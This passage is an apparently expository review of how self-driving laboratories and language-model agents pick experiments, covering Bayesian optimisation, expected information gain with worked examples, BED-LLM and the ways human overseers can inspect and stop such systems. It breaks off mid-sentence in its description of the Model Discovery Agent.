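# How autonomous research agents choose experiments under human oversight

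## The experiment loop in an autonomous laboratory

A self-driving laboratory combines automated instruments with software that uses earlier results to select the next experiment. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists build these laboratories to search among more recipes than they could try one by one. The software may be a simple statistical program or an agent built on a large language model. The experiments may be physical, such as a reaction in a droplet, or computational, such as a simulation. The software makes choices that scientists used to make, and the people responsible for the work have to decide how much of the choosing to keep for themselves.

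King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term "self-driving" for laboratories where the selection and interpretation of experiments form a closed loop, so robots alone are not enough. In each cycle, the laboratory represents what is known, selects an experiment, translates it into a protocol that the equipment can execute, runs it, analyses the data, and updates the model.

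### One campaign, step by step

A campaign is a series of experiments under one objective, one budget and one set of limits. *Programmable Light-Driven Color Tuning of Perovskite Quantum Dots* (Jha, Mukhin and colleagues, 2025) describes several campaigns from a laboratory at North Carolina State University. Quantum dots are semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across that glow when light excites them, and the colour of perovskite dots depends on their chemical composition. The team mixed dots containing bromide with a liquid that releases chlorine or iodine under ultraviolet light. The glow shifts towards blue as chloride replaces the bromide, or towards red as iodide does.

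The software controlled the light intensity, the crystal concentration, the amount of halogen-bearing liquid and the reaction time. It tracked the wavelength of the emitted light, the width of the emission peak (narrower means a purer colour) and an estimate of the share of absorbed light that the crystals re-emit. The goal was a bright, narrow peak at a wavelength the researchers had chosen.

Each campaign began with five experiments spread evenly over the allowed settings, because there were no results to predict from yet. The software then fitted a surrogate model to the results, in this case a Gaussian process. A surrogate model is a statistical model that predicts the outcomes of untried experiments and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, explain that a Gaussian process keeps a distribution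 of possible curves instead of fitting a single one. The curves are close together near measured points, where the uncertainty is small, and spread apart farther away. How quickly they spread depends on an assumption about how similar the results of neighbouring settings should be.

The software then ranks candidate experiments using a score called the acquisition function. A common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate's result is predicted to beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best brightness so far is 80. Candidate A has a predicted brightness of 80, give or take 1, and candidate B has a predicted brightness of 75, give or take 10. If the uncertainties are bell-shaped, A's expected improvement is about 0.4 and B's is about 2.0. B ranks higher despite its lower predicted brightness because its result is more likely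 to be far above 80.

Jha and colleagues needed to score several results at once, so they rated each candidate by how far it was expected to extend the best available trade-offs between brightness and a narrow peak. In every round, the software generated 1,024 candidate settings, scored them and refined the best by a local search. Any candidate with a predicted wavelength more than 2 nanometres from the target scored zero.

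The selected experiment is still only a row of numbers, which must be turned into a protocol that the equipment can run. According to *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), a protocol must specify quantities, device settings, tolerances, stopping rules and recovery actions. In this system, pumps drew up the liquids in order, pushed a 10-microlitre droplet into a transparent tube and rocked it under the lamp for the chosen time. A spectrometer read the droplet about once a minute, a script extracted the three results, the system rinsed itself, and the software refitted the surrogate model with the new data. After the five starting runs, each target colour took fewer than 30 chosen experiments.

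A run can finish without producing a trustworthy result. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Science in Space* that a pump may complete its command without anyone knowing what volume it delivered. In a closed loop, the false value then enters the surrogate and skews later choices of experiment. To guard against this, Jha and colleagues checked their in-line brightness estimate against a benchtop instrument and found close agreement. They also repeated one fixed recipe five times among randomly chosen ones to look for drift or contamination, and found neither.

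### What the model does not know

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Wakabayashi and Otsuka write a measurement as *y* = *f*(*x*) + *ε*, where *x* is the settings, *f*(*x*) is the material's underlying response and *ε* is noise. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about *f*, which more data could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty is the scatter in *ε*. Repeating an experiment at the same settings shows how large that scatter is but doesn't make the next result any less variable.

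The five repeats in the quantum-dot laboratory put a bound on the variation between identical runs. Wavelength varied by less than 1.3 per cent, brightness by less than 1.8 per cent and peak width by less than 1.5 per cent. That is good reproducibility for chemistry, but a 1.3 per cent variation in wavelength is not negligible here, because 1.3 per cent of 480 nanometres is about 6 nanometres and the campaigns aimed to land within 4 nanometres of the target. If the true scatter were close to the bound, a single hit or miss would be weak evidence about the recipe.

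A surrogate's stated uncertainties can be trusted if they are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about nine in ten results should fall inside its 90 per cent ranges. A surrogate can make accurate predictions without being well calibrated. Jha and colleagues report that their surrogate's predictions explained over 95 per cent of the variation in the measurements. This shows that the central predictions were good, but not whether the error bars were the right size.

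The acquisition function uses the size of the error bars directly, so changing them can change which experiment is chosen. In the example above, if candidate B's uncertainty fell from 10 to 2, its expected improvement would fall from 2.0 to about 0.004, and A would be chosen by a wide margin even though no predicted value had changed. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks calibration above raw accuracy for laboratories where instruments drift and protocols change.

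### Three aims that share one loop

The same methods can serve three purposes, which the literature often conflates. Active learning chooses data to improve a model with few measurements. Hypothesis discrimination chooses the experiment for which rival explanations predict the most different results. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best conditions and models other conditions only as far as that helps to find them.

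The quantum-dot work ran experiments for all three purposes. To map how the settings affect the emitted light, the team trained surrogate models on 17 evenly spread experiments and used them to find that reaction time mostly governed the exchange with chloride, while light intensity mostly governed the exchange with iodide. To find good recipes, the team ran the optimisation campaigns. To test whether light itself drove the reaction, they switched the lamp on and off. The colour changed only while the lamp was on, and the reactor stayed at 23 °C through three hours at full intensity, which counts against heating as the cause. People designed this last test; an optimiser searching for a bright peak at 480 nanometres would have had no reason to propose running the reaction in the dark.

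Learning and optimisation are confused partly because their software barely differs. *Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling for Bayesian Experimental Design and Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) notes that the same code can do either if only the acquisition function is changed. The vocabulary also causes confusion. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) states that Bayesian optimisation is not a method for inferring a model's parameters, but also reports that machine-learning researchers use "active learning" as a broader name for the same approximate procedure. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that active learning usually tries to improve a model's predictions, which does not necessarily improve the estimates of the physical constants in the model.

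Choosing the wrong aim wastes experiments. *Active Learning and Bayesian Optimization* (2023) warns that a purely exploratory score can use many samples to improve the surrogate everywhere without getting closer to the goal. A pure optimiser may find a good recipe but give little understanding of why it works.

One formula in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) puts the aims side by side. The next experiment is the one with the highest value of

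*expected usefulness* + *η* × *information* − *λ* × *cost* − *κ* × *risk*

where information means how much the result should reveal about a chosen unknown, and the Greek letters are weights. Set *η* to zero and the laboratory optimises. Drop the usefulness term and it learns; if the unknown is which of several hypotheses is true, it discriminates between them. The weights are where human priorities enter. The last term also has a limit that is easy to miss: a penalty on risk is not a prohibition, since a large enough promise of information will outweigh it.

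### From Adam to language-model agents

The earliest approach was to choose experiments that discriminate between hypotheses. The robot scientist Adam, which King's group described in papers of 2004 and 2009, investigated the functions of individual yeast genes. It represented background biology and competing hypotheses in formal logic, selected experiments to separate the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles. He is judging a system he built, but its design did contain every step of the loop. Its successor Eve, which King's survey dates to 2015, was used for early drug discovery and relied more on efficient search than on explicit hypotheses. King traces today's self-driving laboratories to Eve.

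Search then became the dominant style. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone, Gusev and colleagues, 2020) describes a free-roaming robot that used ordinary laboratory instruments to look for catalysts that make hydrogen from water. Over eight days, the robot performed 688 experiments across ten variables and found mixtures six times more active than those it started with.

Language models brought in another kind of chooser. Coscientist, a 2023 system built on OpenAI's GPT-4, searched the internet and technical documentation, wrote code and ran chemistry on automated equipment. By 2026 an OpenAI agent connected to the robotic laboratory of the company Ginkgo Bioworks had worked through more than 36,000 reactions, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

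Until recently, equipment limited which experiments these systems could choose, since a laboratory could run only the procedures its engineers had built. *Self-Building Labs* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes a system that starts from a scientific goal and also designs the laboratory, including its layout, a simulated copy, the robots' skills and the workflows. The system was physically tested on a quantum-dot synthesis. This removes a safeguard that overseers never had to write down, because a missing capability no longer rules out an experiment.

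### What an overseer must be able to do

Most self-driving laboratories fall in the middle of King's six-level scale of autonomy, where people specify the objective, the available actions and the boundaries, and the system does the rest. To keep real authority over this arrangement, a person needs to know which experiment the system proposes and why, and to be able to change the choice, forbid it, and stop the experiment once it is under way. Researchers use *legibility* to mean how well an overseer can tell what an experiment will do and why the system chose it. *Steerability* is how reliably the overseer's input changes what comes next. The overseer needs these abilities in a different form at each step of the loop.

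| Step | What the overseer needs | Example from the quantum-dot laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Represent what is known | To know which data and assumptions the model rests on | A rule that discards extreme data points before training |
| Score candidates | To know why the winner won, and to change the objective | The 2-nanometre window around the target colour |
| Write the protocol | To know what the equipment will do, and to forbid it | Liquid volumes, lamp strength, exposure time |
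| Run it | To stop it | A droplet already under the lamp |
| Analyse the result | To know how the numbers arose, and to reject a bad measurement | The script that reads the spectra |
| Update | To know what the result changed, and to redirect the next choice | The refitted surrogate |

Jha and colleagues removed outliers from the training data to keep the surrogate model stable, which is ordinary practice. But an outlier may be a failed measurement or a discovery, and an overseer who sees only the next proposed experiment cannot tell that the software has removed one.

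When a system chooses experiments with a Gaussian process and an acquisition function, anyone can recompute the predicted value, uncertainty and score behind each choice. With a language model, the stated reason is a paragraph of text, which is harder to check. Chen and colleagues therefore ask that such a system record the information it used, the tools it called, the constraints it checked and the exact experiment that went to the equipment.

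A prohibition takes effect before any reagent moves, but a stop may come too late for the experiment in progress. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory where the emergency stop blocks further submissions but does not interrupt an injection already under way.

The faster a laboratory runs, the less time people have to review each experiment. A person could read every proposal in a campaign of 30 experiments. Rainbow, a multi-robot laboratory at the same university that also makes quantum dots, runs and analyses up to 1,000 experiments a day without human intervention, according to NC State's *Speeding Up Scientific Discovery* (2026). At that rate, it completes one about every 86 seconds, and a reviewer working an eight-hour shift without a break would have about 29 seconds for each. According to NC State's *Meet Rainbow* (2025), the user supplies a target property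 and a number of experiments, and the system decides what to try until it has run that many.

The number of experiments somewhat overstates the number of decisions. Rainbow can run 96 reactions in parallel, so if the software picks a full batch at a time, it chooses ten or eleven times a day. A person could review each batch, but would have to assess 96 recipes at once and would need a summary of the batch's purpose. *Safe-SDL* (2026) warns that as laboratories get faster, the gap between the information the system holds and what its operators know widens, and that operators may end up approving decisions without scrutinizing them.

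Alarms do not close that gap, because they usually monitor the machinery, so a badly chosen experiment that runs smoothly does not trigger them. In the A-Lab in Berkeley, for example, a graduate student gets a message when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, and can log in from bed.

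## Ranking experiments by expected information gain

An experiment can run without a fault and still be badly chosen, so the people who oversee a laboratory need a measure of how much they are likely to learn from an experiment. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed one in 1956, derived from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, for experiments meant to produce knowledge about the world rather than a decision. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, report that statisticians use Lindley's measure widely, for developing prior distributions and models as well as for designing experiments. The expected information gain, or EIG, is the average of this measure over an experiment's possible outcomes.

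### Two forms of one quantity

Shannon's entropy puts a number on uncertainty. Let *θ* be the unknown that the laboratory wants to learn about, and let *p*(*θ*) be the probability that its model currently gives to each possible value. The entropy is

*H*(*θ*) = −Σ *p*(*θ*) log₂ *p*(*θ*)

and its unit is the bit. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the toss of a two-headed coin has none. When experiment *x* gives outcome *y*, Bayes' rule turns *p*(*θ*) into an updated distribution, *p*(*θ* | *y*, *x*), with an entropy of its own. No one knows *y* in advance, so the calculation takes an average, written E, over the outcomes that the model predicts:

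EIG(*x*) = *H*(*θ*) − E[*H*(*θ* | *y*, *x*)]

This is the uncertainty now minus the uncertainty that the laboratory can expect to have left afterwards.

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, also give a second form, which follows in three steps. An entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of a probability, so the difference above is the average of log₂ [*p*(*θ* | *y*, *x*) / *p*(*θ*)]. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the brackets equals *p*(*y* | *θ*, *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*). Splitting the logarithm of this new ratio into two averages gives

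EIG(*x*) = *H*(*y* | *x*) − E[*H*(*y* | *θ*, *x*)]

which is the entropy of the predicted outcome minus the average entropy it would still have if someone knew *θ*. The outcome therefore carries exactly as much information about the unknown as the unknown carries about the outcome. Information theorists call this shared quantity mutual information. It is never negative, and it is zero when the outcome and the unknown are independent.

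### Three tests of two hypotheses

Suppose a laboratory has two hypotheses, *h*1 with probability 0.8 and *h*2 with probability 0.2. The entropy of this belief is 0.72 bits. The laboratory can run three tests, each with a positive or negative result.

| Test | Chance of a positive under *h*1 | Chance of a positive under *h*2 | Entropy of the outcome | Average entropy given the hypothesis | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
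| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.83 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.36 bits |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |
| C (hazardous) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.73 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.65 bits |

The table uses the second form. The first form gives the same answer for test A but takes more steps. A positive result has probability 0.74 and would raise *h*1 to 0.97, leaving 0.18 bits of uncertainty. A negative result has probability 0.26 and would lower *h*1 to 0.31, leaving 0.89 bits. The weighted average is 0.36 bits, so the expected gain is 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 bits.

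A negative result on test A would raise the laboratory's uncertainty from 0.72 to 0.89 bits, but it would still be valuable as evidence against the favoured hypothesis. An experiment has to reduce uncertainty only on average across its possible outcomes, so a reviewer who marked experiments down whenever uncertainty rose would penalise some of the most useful ones.

Test C ranks above test A whatever probabilities the laboratory starts with. Anyone who had C's results could imitate A by flipping about 9 per cent of them at random, so A cannot provide any information that C does not. Lindley used his measure to compare some pairs of experiments without reference to prior beliefs. For most pairs, the ranking depends on the starting probabilities, so people who disagree about those probabilities can disagree about which experiment to run.

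Test B has the least predictable outcome of the three, but its result would provide no information. A laboratory that always ran the experiment with the most uncertain outcome would choose Test B.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) bases a method on the second form and names it Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. BALD looks for an experiment whose outcome is uncertain overall although each hypothesis predicts it confidently, which can happen only if the hypotheses disagree. The paper contrasts BALD with maximum entropy sampling, an older rule that uses only the first term. The older rule works when every measurement is equally noisy, because the second term is then the same for every candidate. When the noise varies, it can repeatedly choose experiments in the noisiest region.

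BALD also saves computation. With the first form, the software must update its beliefs once for every combination of candidate and possible outcome, which means 10,000 updates for 1,000 candidates with ten possible outcomes each. With the second form, it updates its beliefs once, after the latest real result, and then only has to make predictions.

All of these calculations depend on a separate choice of *θ*, the unknown to be learned about. Rainforth and colleagues note that *θ* can be almost anything the model can simulate, including a physical constant, the location of the best recipe or a set of future predictions. The model may also need nuisance parameters that nobody wants to learn about. BALD usually scores information about a model's parameters, but *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that this can differ from the information that would improve the model's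 predictions. Two people who agree on every probability can still rank experiments differently if they care about different unknowns, so an overseer needs to know which unknown an EIG score refers to before interpreting it.

### Information and improvement

Most self-driving laboratories rank experiments with optimisation scores instead. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, give the formula for expected improvement when the surrogate is a Gaussian process:

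EI = *σ* [*Z* Φ(*Z*) + *φ*(*Z*)], where *Z* = (*μ* − best result so far) / *σ*

Here *μ* is the predicted result, *σ* is its uncertainty, *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at *Z*, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of *Z*. Another common score, the upper confidence bound, is *μ* + *βσ*, where *β* sets how much a candidate's uncertainty raises its score.

In the earlier example of a search for bright quantum dots, the best brightness so far was 80, and the two candidates had predictions of 80 ± 1 and 75 ± 10. The table adds a third candidate with a prediction of 20 ± 10 and assumes that repeated measurements scatter by 1 unit. In the last column, *θ* is the candidate's own true brightness, and the EIG is ½ log₂(1 + *σ*²/noise²).

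| Predicted brightness | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound (*β* = 2) | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ± 1 | 0.4 | 82 | 0.5 bits |
| 75 ± 10 | 2.0 | 95 | 3.3 bits |
| 20 ± 10 | almost 0 | 40 | 3.3 bits |

The EIG formula does not include the predicted value. The dim recipe is therefore as useful as the second one to a laboratory that wants to map the material's response, but useless to a laboratory that wants bright dots.

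The optimisation scores also depend on their settings. If *β* falls below about 0.56, the upper confidence bound ranks the first recipe above the second, and the laboratory shifts from exploring to refining what it already has. The stated goal, "find bright dots", does not determine the value of *β*.

An agent can also use EIG directly for optimisation by defining *θ* as the identity of the brightest recipe. Measuring the dim candidate then yields almost no information, because almost no outcome would suggest that it could plausibly be the brightest.

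### Looking more than one step ahead

A laboratory with money for 20 experiments would ideally choose the whole set that leaves the least uncertainty. Houlsby and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The usual shortcut is to run the experiment with the highest EIG, update the model, and repeat. They cite earlier theoretical work showing that this greedy approach can come close to the best possible result.

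Greedy selection can also fail badly. Suppose two vials each contain compound X or compound Y, with even odds for each, and the question is whether they contain the same compound. Testing one vial gives 0 bits about that question, whatever the result. Testing both answers it, for a gain of 1 bit. A greedy program scores each test individually, so it would give each a zero and prefer any other experiment with even a small expected gain.

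The vial example also shows why the whole model needs updating after each result. After the first test, the odds that the vials match are still even, but the laboratory knows what is in the first vial, so the second test will provide a full bit of information. Rainforth and colleagues warn that software that updates only its beliefs about *θ* discards such information.

One-step rankings can also hide safe alternatives. Test C has nearly twice the EIG of test A, so a greedy program that counts only information picks C, the hazardous test. But if repeated runs of A are independent given the hypothesis, two runs have an EIG of 0.53 bits, three have 0.61 and four have 0.66, slightly more than a single run of C. A list of single experiments doesn't include the option of running A four times, so a reviewer would see it only if someone asked for it.

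Torresi and Friederich apply look-ahead within a single experiment. Making a perovskite solar cell takes several stages, and the cell's efficiency can be measured only at the end, but cheaper measurements along the way can help predict it. Their method scores the last stage by expected improvement and each earlier stage by the average score it is likely to make available at the next. The software can then set a half-finished sample aside, start another, and return to the first if it still looks promising. In simulated two-stage processes, the method outperformed standard Bayesian optimisation, even when the early measurement was very simple and the final one very complex. The method also creates more decisions that an overseer might want to see, since the software can continue or stop at every stage.

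### Why the calculation is expensive

EIG is easy to compute for tests A, B and C because each has two outcomes and there are two hypotheses. A spectrum or a growth curve has a continuous range of outcomes, and a realistic model has many unknown quantities. The standard approach is then nested Monte Carlo, which estimates the second form by simulation:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random from current beliefs and simulate an outcome from it.
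2. Calculate the probability of that outcome under the hypothesis that produced it.
3. Draw *M* fresh hypotheses and average the outcome's probability under them, to estimate how likely it was overall.
4. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.
5. Repeat *N* times and average.

The third step is a simulation inside a simulation, so the number of model evaluations grows as *N* × *M*. With *N* at 10,000 and *M* at 100, scoring one candidate takes a million evaluations. If each took a second, the score would take more than 11 days.

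The convergence rates in Rainforth and colleagues' review imply that cutting the typical error to a tenth takes about 1,000 times the computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. When *M* is small, the estimate also overstates an experiment's expected information gain on average. The review describes a 2022 method that removes this bias by combining estimates made with different values of *M*, and that restores the convergence rate of an ordinary average.

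Variational bounds avoid the inner simulation by replacing the difficult probability with an approximation that the software fits once and reuses. One version approximates the updated beliefs. It gives a score that never exceeds the true EIG, because no approximation can, on average, give the true hypothesis a higher log-probability than the correct updated beliefs do. For test A, a crude approximation might give *h*1 a probability of 0.9 after a positive result and 0.5 after a negative one, when the correct figures are 0.97 and 0.31. The bound would then be 0.29 bits, compared with a true EIG of 0.36 bits. Fitting the approximation more closely raises the bound towards the true EIG.

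Other approximations give upper bounds, and having both bounds shows how far off the score could be. A laboratory that ranks experiments by their lower bounds alone may run the less informative of two experiments because its lower bound is tighter.

Many of these methods also improve the experiment and the approximation together by repeatedly adjusting both in the direction that raises the score. This works well for continuous settings such as temperature but is harder for discrete choices such as the catalyst, because there is no small step from one catalyst to another.

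In *Accelerated Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design via Conditional Density Estimation and Informative Data*, Huang, Wang and Wu (2025) rewrite the nested integral for Gaussian-process models as an ordinary double integral and train a separate model to estimate the ratio of probabilities inside it. They mention that a rival approach based on neural networks needed up to 20 hours of training on one graphics processor.

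A third strategy does nearly all the computation before the campaign. In deep adaptive design, developers train a neural network on simulated campaigns to choose experiments that maximise the total information gained over the series. During the real campaign, the network takes in the results so far and returns the next experiment almost at once, without updating a surrogate model or comparing candidates. According to Rainforth and colleagues, such networks have chosen better experiments than greedy methods, partly because they account for later experiments. The quality of their choices is limited by the quality of the simulator used to train them.

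Planned choices of this kind are harder to review because a trained network returns only the experiment, without the ranking that a greedy program can show to explain its choice. The overseer can still calculate the experiment's EIG from the underlying model, but a good first experiment in a longer plan may have a low EIG by itself, as the first vial did. A fair review would need the expected information of the whole plan, or at least the follow-up experiments that the network would choose after each likely result.

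### Adding usefulness, cost and risk

Laboratories usually want more than information from an experiment. The formula quoted earlier from *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* combines EIG, its information term, with terms for usefulness, cost and risk. These terms have different units, so the weights on information (*η*), cost (*λ*) and risk (*κ*) convert bits, money and danger to a common scale.

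Suppose tests A and C are equally useful and equally cheap, and *η* is 1. Test A is harmless, but test C has a 5 per cent chance of releasing a toxic gas. If *κ* is 5, test C scores 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40 and beats test A, which scores 0.36. If *κ* is 10, test C scores 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15 and loses. Test A becomes the better choice when *κ* rises above about 5.9.

Few people have an intuition for whether the weight *κ* should be 5 or 10, so it helps to translate it into a decision. A test that settled the question completely would gain 0.72 bits, so with *κ* at 5 it would score above zero even with a 14 per cent chance of a release. An overseer who finds that unacceptable should raise *κ* or set a hard limit that applies whatever the score. If the list of candidates also includes "run test A four times", the question becomes whether avoiding the hazard is worth three more runs.

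The same paper also gives a longer version that covers the whole campaign and adds terms for better prediction, causal understanding, explanation and novelty. The paper describes this version as schematic and leaves open how to measure novelty or explanation on a scale that can be weighed against bits of information.

*Cost-informed Bayesian reaction optimization* illustrates the cost term by comparing a standard optimiser with one that accounts for the price of ligands, the molecules that bind to a metal catalyst and tune its behaviour. In 100 simulated runs on data from a well-studied reaction, the standard optimiser needed an average of 25 experiments and $1,592 of ligands to pass a 99 per cent yield. The cost-aware one needed 40 experiments but only $1,156 of ligands. Which optimiser is cheaper overall depends on which costs people include in the formula. The $436 saving on ligands disappears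 if each of the 15 extra experiments costs more than about $29 in labour and instrument time.

### How much selection saves

The acceleration factor is the usual measure of how many experiments an algorithm saves. It is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the algorithm needs. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies containing 63 benchmarks. The reported acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust.

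The most common reference method is random sampling, whose performance is easy to predict. After 69 random experiments, there is an even chance that at least one falls in the top 1 per cent of the search space. An acceleration factor of 6 would reduce that to 11 or 12 experiments. Few chemists choose experiments at random, so this reduction doesn't show how much a laboratory would gain by replacing its current practice.

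Of the 33 acceleration factors that Adesiji and colleagues list individually, seven come from studies that ran both campaigns physically, and the rest come from simulations or replayed old data. The physical comparisons have a median of 18, so the acceleration is not an artefact of simulation. But three of the seven come from the same research group, and groups with disappointing results may be less likely to publish a benchmark. Only about 40 per cent of the self-driving laboratory papers in the review's initial search reported one.

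Nearly all of these campaigns were also searching for a best result, so they support optimisation scores more than EIG. One exception mapped phase boundaries, the conditions at which a material changes its structure. In a computational comparison, it needed one twenty-fifth as many measurements as random sampling.

The advantage over random sampling shrinks later in a campaign. Adesiji and colleagues tracked the enhancement factor, which is the algorithm's best result divided by the reference method's best after the same number of experiments. It typically peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable variable and then declined, because a random search eventually finds good results too. For a laboratory adjusting four variables, the peak would come at 40 to 80 experiments.

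Fewer studies compare optimisers with people. In one search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and a well-tuned optimiser needed ten. The optimiser could add little because there was only one variable to adjust.

Chemists at Princeton worked with computer scientists and the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb on a larger comparison. Princeton University's *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial intelligence* (2021) describes their optimisation software and the game they used to record how chemists choose experiments. The test reaction was a direct arylation, which joins two ring-shaped molecules. According to *CIME4R*, a paper on software for inspecting such campaigns, players and the optimiser could choose among 12 ligands, four bases and four solvents, which makes 192 combinations before counting the two numerical settings.

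Adesiji and colleagues report a comparison of 50 expert chemists with 50 runs of the optimiser, with up to 100 experiments each. Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher. By the fifteenth, the optimiser had overtaken them on average. It consistently passed a 99 per cent yield within 100 experiments, and within 50 it found the best conditions in the search space, which none of the chemists did.

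The early lead probably reflects what each side knew at the start. Chemists have seen similar reactions and can guess which ligands will work, while the optimiser began with random choices. In the campaign that *CIME4R* reconstructs, the optimiser then spent three rounds on the best ligand it had found. In the fourth round, it tried different ligands while holding the base and solvent fixed, which led it to a 100 per cent yield.

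The comparison covered only one reaction, and people had drawn up the list of ingredients beforehand, so it tested how well each side chose from a list, not how well it could create one. In this test, a project limited to five experiments would have done better with a chemist, and one that could run 15 or more would have done better with the optimiser. A project can also combine the two. Benjamin Shields, who wrote the software, told Princeton University that he had tried to include ways for people to "inject what they know about a reaction".

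## Language-model agents as choosers of experiments

Large language models learn from many texts on chemistry and biology, so they might give an automated laboratory the head start that chemists had over the optimiser in the Princeton comparison. Developers have tried three designs, which differ in how much of the choice of experiments they leave to the model.

In direct choice, the language model reads the results so far, reasons in text and chooses the next experiment. With elicited probabilities, the language model supplies hypotheses and a probability for each outcome under each hypothesis, and separate code computes the expected information gain (EIG). With fitted models, the language model writes candidate explanations as equations or short programs. Statistical software then fits them to the data and uses their predictions to choose the experiment.

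### Elicited probabilities: BED-LLM

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, tested elicited probabilities mainly on 20 Questions, the game in which a player identifies a hidden person, animal or thing by asking yes-or-no questions. Each question is an experiment, the answer is its outcome, and the hidden target is the unknown *θ*. Suppose the program already knows that the target is a man born in the twentieth century. The next turn goes as follows:

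1. The language model lists people who might be the target. For each one, the code obtains the model's probability for every earlier answer, deletes anyone who does not fit, and gives the rest equal probability.
2. The model proposes a varied set of questions.
3. For every question and every remaining person, the code reads off the model's probability of each answer and computes the question's EIG.
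4. The program asks the question with the highest EIG.
5. It adds the answer to the history and starts again.

As an example of the third step, suppose five people remain and the question is whether the target is European. The model might give "yes" a probability of 99 per cent for Hugh Laurie, 90 per cent for Banksy, and 1 per cent each for Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. The average probability of "yes" is then 38 per cent, which gives an entropy of 0.96 bits. If the target were known, the answer's entropy would average 0.16 bits across the five people. The question's EIG is the difference, 0.80 bits.

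In Choudhury and colleagues' illustration, asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an EIG of only 0.01 bits. Like test B in the previous section, the question has an unpredictable answer that reveals almost nothing.

The code's first step deletes candidates that don't fit the evidence, because language models don't keep track of evidence reliably. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o often suggested targets that contradicted earlier answers and narrowed its suggestions to a few targets too early. Both problems got worse as the history grew longer.

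A language model also lacks a single consistent set of probabilities. In a guessing game, its implied probabilities depend on whether it names a possible target and then predicts the answer to a question, or does the reverse. BED-LLM names the target first, because a model's uncertainty about a "yes" or "no" is easier to measure than its uncertainty about every possible target. Reversing the order cut GPT-4o's success rate on animals from 93 to 70 per cent. The reverse order may suit a laboratory with two or three rival mechanisms and an instrument that returns a whole spectrum, because the outcomes there are more complicated than the hypotheses.

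BED-LLM identified the target more often than direct prompting, by an average of 37.4 percentage points across all set-ups. The table shows GPT-4o's success rates, in per cent, on 100 targets of each kind, with standard errors of up to 5 points.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes the next question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| GPT-4o reasons in text, then writes the question | 62 | 63 | 49 |
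| GPT-4o picks from BED-LLM's candidates by judgement | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Code picks the question with the least predictable answer | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Code picks by EIG, without deleting misfits | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Full BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

GPT-4o identified 50 of the 100 celebrities when it judged for itself which of BED-LLM's candidate questions was most informative, and 86 when code computed the EIG. Evidently, it could supply the inputs to the calculation more reliably than it could do the calculation itself. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model might judge better. Computing EIG also did not make up for bad hypotheses, since without the deletions, the success rate on animals and things fell below that of direct prompting.

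The gains were smaller when the program had to learn a user's taste in films from five multiple-choice questions. Most laboratory experiments are more like that task than like 20 Questions, because their outcomes are noisy and the possible explanations overlap.

The usefulness of a language model's probabilities also depends on how well it judges scientific evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models results from published biology studies and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tended to rank true hypotheses above false ones, but their probabilities scored no better overall than answering 50 per cent every time.

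Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Ibis0, to produce better-calibrated probabilities. Code that used these probabilities to choose experiments by expected information gain (EIG) obtained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model prompted to choose experiments itself. The comparison changed both the source of the probabilities and the method of choosing, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

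### Fitted models: Model Discovery Agent

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, gives the language model a much smaller role. His system, MDA, uses it only to propose explanations, and ordinary code does everything else. One of its tests was ChemBench, a set of 57 simulated enzyme reactions. The task is to find the equation that links a reaction's rate to seven settings: four concentrations, the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the acidity.

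MDA starts with three measurements and up to 21 equations, of which nine are standard mechanisms and the rest come from the language model. The code fits the constants in each equation to the data, then weights each equation in proportion to exp(−BIC/2), where BIC is the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with every extra constant.

To choose an experiment, the code searches for the settings *x* at which the equations disagree most:

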